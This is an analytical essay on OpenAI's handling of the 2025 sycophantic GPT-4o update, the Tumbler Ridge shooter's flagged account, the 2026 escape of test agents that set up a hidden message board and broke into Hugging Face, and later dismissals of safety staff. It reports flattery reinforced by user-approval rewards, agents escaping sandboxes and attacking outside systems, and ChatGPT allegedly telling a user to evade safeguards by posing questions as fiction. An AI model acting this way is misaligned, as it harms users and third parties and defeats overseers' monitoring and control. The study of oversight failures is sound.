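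OpenAI's own files may contain better evidence. D'Angelo served on the board before and after the dismissal, with Altman as chief executive both times but under different governance rules. If the later board has received prompt and accurate reports, a weak board and a broken relationship probably explain much of the earlier trouble. If the later directors have also learned of major decisions from social media, Altman's conduct is the more likely cause. It would also help to compare Altman with other powerful founders, including Anthropic's, who hold a majority of the votes on most matters.

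Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think one person should control such powerful AI, "no matter how good their intents are". He was explaining why they had refused to give that control to Musk, who left the board in 2018. He said his experience with startups had taught him that leaders rarely give up power over a successful company.

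## Two OpenAI decisions in 2025

It is unclear whether anyone warned Musk about Grok's images before the scandal, but OpenAI staff did raise concerns about two decisions the company made in 2025. In April it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, although some of its testers thought something was wrong. In June it banned a user who had described gun violence, but it did not tell the police, although some employees wanted to. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The company considered the staff's concerns both times, so staff silence cannot explain either decision.

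### The April update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that during reinforcement learning the company scores the model's answers with several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe or popular.

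The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The new version praised people extravagantly, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

The best outside account is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Together with the post-mortem, it shows what OpenAI knew before the launch.

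| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff, known as a "vibe check" | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

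None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had not made research on related problems part of its launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. A member of the team said the version was too eager to keep conversations going and validate the user. Both accounts could be true if the decision-makers heard only that the model felt off. The warning they received would then have lacked its most useful detail,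 which would be a mild form of suppression.

OpenAI decided to launch the update because the users who tried it had liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the model's flattery. ChatGPT told one user, who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

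### The case for launching

Testers' impressions are hard to weigh because they aren't measured on a scale, and these testers did not all object to the same thing. People who have spent years shaping a chatbot's voice may also dislike any change to it. If OpenAI had held back every update that felt slightly off to somebody, it might have released very few. It could also withdraw a bad update quickly, as it did with this one.

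The A/B test could not show whether the testers were right to object. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 70% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 16%. Suppose also that 80% of sound updates do well with users. If users dislike the fault and only 20% of faulty updates do well, a good A/B result lowers the chance to about 4%, and launching looks reasonable. But if the fault is flattery and users enjoy it, faulty updates do at least as well as sound ones, so a good result leaves the chance at about 16% or raises it. OpenAI took the result as reassurance, although a flattering model would probably have produced the same result.

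The training made this worse. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn them, so the company was partly testing the update on what it had just rewarded. Prendergast's boss has the same problem when he pays an analyst for agreeing with him and then treats the agreement as evidence.

Harm to a small group is also easy to miss in an average. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people, and some of them might well have preferred a chatbot that agreed with them.

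Willison (2025), writing on his blog, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks. That seems right, but OpenAI did not have to choose between them. Work on sycophancy tests was already under way, so it could have delayed the update for a few weeks and measured the problem the testers had sensed.

### Did the new launch rules hold?

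On 2 May, OpenAI said the launch had been "the wrong call" and promised to change its process. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

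The rollback only partly corrected the problem. It restored a version from late March, and Altman conceded that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT kept giving some users sycophantic replies through the spring and summer. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to it. Nine went to hospital and three died. This does not establish that ChatGPT caused each crisis, and few can have resulted from the April update, which was live for only about four days.

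GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August and was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems. The new tests may have contributed to these improvements.

It is less clear whether OpenAI would now block an update that users like. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman followed with a "code red" to improve the chatbot's speed, reliability and personalization, according to Newsday. A manager who blocked a flattering but popular update would have made the daily-user goal harder to reach. Daily use is also a doubtful measure of benefit. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with MIT in 2024,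 the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because troubled people use it more. OpenAI's most important promise was that it would stop a launch on testers' impressions alone, and there is no known public example of it doing so.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers examined it. About a dozen employees then discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and some urged the company to do so, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The threshold for alerting police was a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case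 did not meet it, so OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) confirms. Provincial officials complain that OpenAI did not mention the flagged account at their 11 February meeting with the company and waited until the next day to ask for a police contact, according to Particle.news's *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*. The OpenAI staff at that meeting may not have known about the account.

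The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT either. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the user had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the user's name became public.

### Who decided

The public accounts conflict over who made the decision. Fortune (2026), also drawing on the Journal, says the dozen employees made it themselves, while The Decoder attributes it to management. O'Leary mentions a human review but names nobody.

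*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty lawsuits, filed in September 2026 by people present at the shooting, that give a much more damaging account. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles politics and public relations, then allegedly overruled the investigators with Altman's approval. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but lacks direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the claim that Lehane was involved was "absolutely false". He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations plays no part in these decisions. He did not tell Bond who made the decision in this case.

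If the plaintiffs are right, the main problem was decision rights, because the people trained to assess threats could not act on their own assessment. If Kwon is right, the threshold probably mattered more than who applied it. The courts may settle this. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 Tumbler Ridge cases in one federal court, including one brought by British Columbia, and notes that OpenAI has not yet responded on the merits in any of them. The province relies partly on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist's duty to people whom a patient threatens, but no court has applied that duty to an AI company.

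### The case for not calling the police

OpenAI's judgement in June 2025 was defensible under its own rule. O'Leary maintains that the company saw no credible and imminent planning, and it was right at least that no attack was imminent, since none came for eight months. Novelists and frightened students also write about shootings, and a police visit can traumatise or endanger them. People who expect a company to report their conversations may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have steered them towards help. OpenAI has also argued that too many referrals could distress young people, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, the law firm representing the victims.

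The trade-off can be steep. In a hypothetical example, reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with detailed talk of violence, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict rule requires a target, a means and a time, while a flexible rule accepts a worrying overall pattern.

| Rule | Future attackers referred | Other users referred | Referrals per attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 of 5 | 10 | 11 |
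| Flexible | 4 of 5 | 500 | 126 |

Referrals under the strict rule are far more likely to be correct, but the rule misses four of the five attackers. The flexible rule makes about 163 more referrals of people who would never have hurt anyone for each additional attacker it finds. Whether that is worth it depends on what the police do with a referral. An armed visit is a heavy burden on everyone involved, but an officer could instead start by checking what the police already know.

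That might have mattered in this case, because Mother Jones reports that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by the user. A rule that requires a complete plan in the chats OpenAI holds makes no allowance for evidence held elsewhere. Still, the police had not prevented the attack with what they knew, and one more report might not have changed that.

The chats are not public, so outsiders cannot check how OpenAI applied its rule. In September 2026 Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the user to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources. If reviewers saw exchanges like these in June 2025, the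 decision is much harder to defend.

### How the rules on contacting police changed

OpenAI said it had begun loosening its criteria for referring users before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months earlier. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would refer the June account if the company discovered it today.

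If the looser criteria were in force before February, OpenAI would have referred this account had it reviewed the accounts already banned for violence. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for such a review, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

O'Leary's letter also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the automated thresholds. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the letter came two days after a meeting that disappointed ministers, and that the justice minister had threatened legislation. In April, Altman apologized to the town.

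OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They refer the most serious cases for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and, for difficult cases, outside expertise. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The rule still requires the risk to be imminent, so it could exclude someone who might attack in eight months, depending on how flexibly reviewers read that word.

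Staff kept arguing about this after the shooting. According to a brief entry in AI Law Wiki (2026), the Journal reported on 2 May 2026 that employees had raised alarms about the company's failures to alert police to users planning violence. The entry does not give the number of employees or identify the cases. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are the ones who make money from them. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats.

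OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It also said it would restrict the information ChatGPT gives users about past mass attacks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown of the figure. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, though regular reports are due from early 2027. Those reports will be useful if they show how many referrals turned out to involve a real danger, because a count of referrals alone would reward OpenAI for making more of them.

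### Metrics and doctrine

Both decisions can be explained without an authoritarian leader. In April the disagreement largely matched people's jobs. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disliked the update, while Turley's product team, which was overseeing it, judged its work partly by how often users came back. A different head of product using the same measure would probably have launched it too. The June decision is harder to classify, because colleagues read the same chats and disagreed, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they differed in temperament, training or how they understood the rule. In both cases the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to be careful, as it had been on the engineers before the Challenger launch.

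In the April launch, OpenAI relied on what it could count in place of what it wanted to know, much as the American military relied on body counts in Vietnam. But officers had reasons to inflate body counts, whereas OpenAI's A/B results seem to have been reported honestly. Better reporting would not have helped OpenAI, because the results were accurate but did not measure what it wanted to know.

The rule on contacting police was closer to doctrine. Like Aman's concept in 1973, it specified what had to be present before anyone should worry, and it let reviewers set aside a disturbing pattern because one element was missing. The comparison is imperfect because the concept was a belief about Egypt that new facts could refute. The "credible and imminent" standard is mostly a choice about how many false alarms to accept to prevent one attack, so no single conversation could have proved it wrong.

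A company could improve such a rule by finding out what happened to the people it decided not to report. OpenAI learned about the flattery within two days because users complained. When it banned an account without telling the police, it had no comparable way to discover a mistake, and in this case it found out from the news.

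## Warnings before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to check whether the intruders had reached any of its data. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that the intruders were its own agents.

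Several people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem before the Hugging Face incident, the first about seven weeks earlier. Two employees had also told executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. None of this stopped the tests for more than a couple of days.

### What staff had seen

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI's shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds some details.

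| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew, and who did not | Who could stop the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team knew; the leaders who later handled the July outage apparently did not | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a message board in a hacking test called ExploitGym | On-call responders knew; the same leaders apparently did not | On-call staff advised that stopping was unnecessary; OpenAI does not say who had the final word |
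| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocks out a shared software service; responders find that agents have taken control of it, and rebuild it | Responders and leaders knew of the takeover; the leaders did not know of the message board | Those handling the incident, who took the service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | As above | Whoever approved the restart, whom OpenAI does not name |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nobody had the information to act |
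| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in; OpenAI contacts it as a customer | Neither company knew whose agents were responsible | As above |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads responders to Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | Responders, then both companies | Responders, who stopped the test |

OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help on 20 July to connect the attack to its own systems. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials and that its records of the attack contained one of OpenAI's server addresses.

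The May observation is the hardest to assess because OpenAI has not explained what the team did with it. The team may have told nobody, or it may have told someone who did not pass it on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Those faults need different remedies. OpenAI needed a clearer duty to report if the team kept the observation to itself, but that duty would have changed nothing if a manager heard about it and let it drop.

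OpenAI's two documents also differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the post that they "should have". In the post, it also admitted that weaknesses in how staff responded to and escalated the early signals contributed to the incident. That is a plainer admission than the American military made about its count of the Viet Cong, or than OpenAI has made about Tumbler Ridge.

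### The advice of 27 June

Before the break-in, the on-call responders knew more about what was happening than anyone else. They knew about the messages and that agents were using the shared service to reach other parts of the network.

They may have had a sensible reason for letting the test continue. ExploitGym asks agents to find and exploit security flaws, so a hacking alert during the test can look like a sign that the test is working. Aman's analysts had the same difficulty in 1973, when troops massing at the canal looked like an exercise because Egypt had announced one. To see that something was wrong, a responder had to know what the test allowed. The agents were supposed to work separately, and they had permission to attack the targets in their assigned tasks but not the service that every test shared.

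A security engineer on call may not have known that. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. A security specialist would tend to ask whether an outsider had got in, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, would be more likely to ask why the agents were cooperating.

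The alert may also have stood out less at the time than it does in a seven-row table. The Decoder cites four people who told Reuters that OpenAI often runs many evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled that month or how many proved harmless.

### The restart on 7 July

By the evening of 5 July, responders had found an unauthorized user account and signs that agents had complete control of the shared service. They blocked the weakness the agents had used, withdrew the login details the tests had shared, and rebuilt the service. On 6 July OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the software. The tests resumed the next day.

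The repair of the software flaw was prompt and fairly thorough, but the agents that had found it were still in use. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, and within about a day the agents had made a new one and found another way to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, four days after the restart.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or what it meant. If so, they restarted the tests believing they had dealt with a faulty product, although their on-call staff had linked the activity to cooperating agents ten days earlier.

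OpenAI's later account fits poorly with an earlier report in Fortune (2026). On 6 August, after OpenAI executives had spoken at a security conference, the magazine reported that the company had discovered its models' messages in early July and removed the models' ability to post them. The article described this as a not entirely successful attempt to curtail the messaging. In OpenAI's account, nobody in charge knew of the messages, and the board disappeared as a side effect of the rebuilding.

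The two versions may be compatible. The executives could have been describing what the repairs did, using knowledge the company gained later, or Fortune could have condensed the timeline. But if the leaders did know about the messages on 5 July, they restarted the tests knowing that agents had been cooperating without permission. OpenAI has not published the records of the July incident, including who read the notes from 27 June, that would settle the question.

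### The employees' emails

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, The New York Times, 29 September 2026) describes emails that the reporters had seen. Months before the break-in, two employees told executives in these emails that they were worried about the testing of the newest models. They thought OpenAI was not monitoring the models well enough to judge how capable they were or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

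凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, adds that, according to the two employees, OpenAI added no safeguards in response. They also said that colleagues had been raising concerns about the tests for months, and that the company ignored them or moved too slowly each time. The reporters saw messages in which staff asked whether the software OpenAI used for everyday security work had flaws.

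OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He conceded that it needed to improve its practices faster, and said it had slowed some development work and was changing its research and testing to make them more secure.

The emails are better evidence than most of what is public about Grok's images or the ChatGPT update, because the employees wrote them before the break-in, without hindsight. The warning was also specific, and OpenAI has since confirmed a gap of the kind it described. The company had software that reads a model's chain of thought (the text in which the model works through a problem) and flags signs of misbehaviour. Before July, OpenAI used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in.

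OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because during its investigation OpenAI made the monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. An alert would also have gone to people much like those who received one on 27 June and advised carrying on. Better monitoring would have made the breach less likely, but somebody would still have had to stop the test.

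The emails have limits as evidence too. The two employees are anonymous, and the public has seen only descriptions of what they wrote. Employees at a large company send executives many warnings, and reporters tend to look for the ones that came true.

### Why nobody stopped the tests

OpenAI's own account best supports the explanation that nobody put the signals together. Separate teams can each act sensibly and still miss a danger this way. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that agents are getting out of control, and that each of three independent signs is five times as likely to appear if they are than if they aren't. Someone who sees one sign should put the chance at about 5%, rising to about 20% with two signs and 56% with all three. If every team would stop a test only above 25%, three teams that each see one sign will carry on, even though one person who saw all three would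 stop.

This explains the restart on 7 July better than it explains the advice of 27 June. The on-call responders had already found out for themselves that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network. From the May observation, they would have learned at most that this had happened before.

Knowing that models had escaped before might even have reassured OpenAI's staff. An unnamed employee told TIME, as quoted by The Decoder, that models had "broken out of sandboxes before" and that staff always tried to patch the holes. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running a model safely. If earlier escapes ended with a patch and no visible harm, staff could easily have come to regard them as routine maintenance, which would be normalization of deviance. The repairs of early July followed the same pattern. But an investigator would need the records of earlier escapes to show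 that standards had slipped, because we can't tell from one employee's remark whether staff once responded more strictly.

Executives themselves cited production pressure as their reason for not slowing down, if the Times describes their emails accurately. It is less clear that a release date explains the events of June and July, because the agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model, played a smaller role. Deadlines could still have mattered indirectly, by leaving too few people to watch the tests or by making any halt unwelcome. OpenAI has not explained why it resumed hacking tests within two days of discovering that agents had seized control of an internal system.

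There is also good evidence that authority was unclear. OpenAI's account of 27 June describes on-call staff giving advice but does not identify who received it and made the decision. Even people with the authority to stop the agents had trouble doing so. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another copy still running. The company is now writing rules on who may pause a test and who may approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

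A shared belief that the models were worse at hacking than they really were may have made all these problems worse. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has acknowledged that the company underestimated them, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. The mistake was easy to make in this kind of test. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off to find out how well the models could hack, so it had to choose how strong a sandbox to use before it knew how skilled they were. Staff who trusted the sandbox would have had less reason to worry about what the agents were doing inside it.

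The two emails reached executives, so they do not fit an explanation based on lost information. On the facts the Times reports, the executives understood the concern and decided that speed mattered more. They accepted a risk rather than suppressing bad news, much as the Pentagon did in 2015 when its reply to the auditors described the risk of overworking its ships in Japan and accepted it. The executives may have thought the risk was small, but they had turned down the monitoring that would have helped them measure it.

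Other executives might have answered differently, but there is little evidence about the character of these ones. OpenAI employees told the Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. The Times identifies the people who answered the emails only as executives. Stuckey did react badly to criticism on another occasion, though one irritable message is weak evidence of his character. In July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems, and he disparaged the lengths they had gone to in a message they could read. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500, 凤凰网 reports.

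Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the company's knowledge. Different people run these companies, so OpenAI's leaders cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI has the most known cases, about a dozen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who has long criticized its safety practices, blames poor security and careless training, but even he thinks its rivals are not much better. The count may also be higher partly because reporters and researchers have been looking closely at OpenAI since July.

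AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff were raising concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A complaint that persists for years usually suggests a structural problem, but Altman and Brockman have helped run the company for nearly all of that time, so they could equally be the cause.

### What OpenAI disclosed

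OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it found the connection and told the public the next day. It published its technical report about five weeks later, including facts that embarrassed the company, such as the advice of 27 June. Few organizations in the military cases published anything comparable so soon.

OpenAI was much less forthcoming about another incident. Earlier in 2026, a group of its agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) describes the events as closely parallel to those that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the incident only in September, after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, so some may well have known before the company published its August report.

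A company can have good reasons to delay disclosure, since it may need time to establish what happened and publishing details could help someone repeat the attack. But OpenAI could have mentioned that there was a second case without giving details. Readers of the August report had no way of knowing that agents had done something similar elsewhere. Knowing this would have made the behaviour look less like an accident of one test.

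The outside reviews had a narrow scope. OpenAI had engaged METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine how the models behaved. Both groups published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that often allows a company to keep the results confidential. The account of what staff and leaders knew therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing that part.

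Some of the people best placed to check that account have also left. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that two of them had worked on the investigation before OpenAI dismissed all three. The company denies that it dismissed them to punish them for speaking out, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### The new escalation rules

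OpenAI announced several changes in August, some already made and others still in development. They match the causes above fairly closely.

| Change | Cause it addresses | Relevance to June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors read the chain of thought in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools | Missing information | These monitors were not running on the tests |
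| A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorized cooperation between agents | Unconnected signals; normalization of deviance | The observations of late May and 27 June would both probably qualify |
| Rules on which teams must join a response | Specialists seeing only their own part | Responders treated the July takeover mainly as a software flaw |
| Rules on who may pause a test and who may approve a restart | Unclear decision rights | Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for either decision |
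| A pause unless responders can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | The burden of proof on whoever wants to stop | On 27 June the default was to continue |
| Tools to halt a type of test across the whole company | Authority without the means to use it | A copy of the research model was still running on 29 July |

The 30-minute rule is the most important change because it decides what happens when nobody is sure. Suppose responders receive 100 severe alerts, of which 5 are real, and within half an hour they can show that 70 of the other 95 are false. That leaves 30 unresolved alerts. If staff may stop a test only when they can prove the danger, and they can prove it in only one of the five real cases, they miss four. Pausing the tests for all 30 alerts would catch those four but cause 25 unnecessary pauses, or about six for each extra real case caught. An unnecessary pause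 wastes computing time and delays research, but it does not send armed police to a teenager's home, as a mistaken report could. OpenAI can therefore accept many more false alarms here than it could when deciding whom to report in Canada.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, but an hour could pass before anyone pauses the test. At Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling one process to controlling large parts of the system in under 13 hours. A one-hour response would have been fast enough then, but it may not be for more capable models. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

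The rule still allows the mistake that responders made in June. Under the rule, responders must decide whether an alert is a false positive. In June, they knew the alert of 27 June was accurate, but apparently thought the agents' behaviour was acceptable in a hacking test. A responder who took the same view today could call the alert a false positive because the behaviour was "expected", and let the test run. The list of behaviours that staff must escalate would prevent this only if it applies to hacking tests without exceptions.

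None of these changes deals directly with the two employees' warning. The changes take effect when a monitor or staff member notices an agent misbehaving, but the employees were complaining that OpenAI was not looking closely enough to notice, and they had no alert to show anyone. A rule requiring executives to answer such complaints in writing, with a copy to the board's safety committee, would have come closer to helping them. It would also have given an executive facing a deadline a reason to reconsider before replying that the tests had to go quickly.

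OpenAI's conduct in September is early, mixed evidence of how much has changed. It disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorized access that nobody had noticed at the time. It then paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September, the day before the Times published its article, it announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

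## Dismissals and departures of OpenAI safety staff

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff three days after it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the three employees say the company punished them for putting safety first.

OpenAI had had similar disputes since 2024. Each time, it gave a reason for the dismissal unrelated to the employee's warnings, and the employee rejected it. The stated reason is weak evidence by itself of why the company dismissed the employee, because an employer that wanted to retaliate would also cite a broken rule. Brian Urquhart's medical leave before Arnhem is ambiguous in the same way.

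### Silence in exchange for shares

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later criticized OpenAI's security, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former staff from the promise and let them keep their shares. Altman said he had not known about the provision for taking back vested shares and that the company had never taken any back.

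The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Former employees are among the few people who know a developer's safety practices and no longer depend on it for a salary. If one stayed silent, an outsider could not tell whether that person was satisfied or bound by a contract. OpenAI also gave the agreement to people regardless of their opinions, so no executive had to decide to punish a critic. A new chief executive who left the standard paperwork unchanged would have silenced the same people, regardless of what Altman knew.

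In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticizing the company, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked that employees be free to go public if no adequate channel existed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

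### Leopold Aschenbrenner

That April, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which cited The Information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed the two men after an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

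Aschenbrenner gave his version in an interview two months later. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything he thought sensitive. OpenAI told him that a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 was confidential. He had also written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he received a formal warning for sending it to the board after a serious security incident. By his account, OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

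OpenAI says the security concerns he raised, including with the board, did not lead to his dismissal. If his recollection is accurate, he may have committed a real breach and still been fired partly in retaliation, because someone who had not written to the board would have kept his job. Executives might also have wanted him gone, regardless of his security concerns, because of what The Decoder describes as his alliance with Ilya Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman five months earlier.

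### The dismissals of October 2026

The 2026 case also seems to have started with a press article. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarizing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI's security team called Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and reportedly found that they had set their chats with him to delete automatically.

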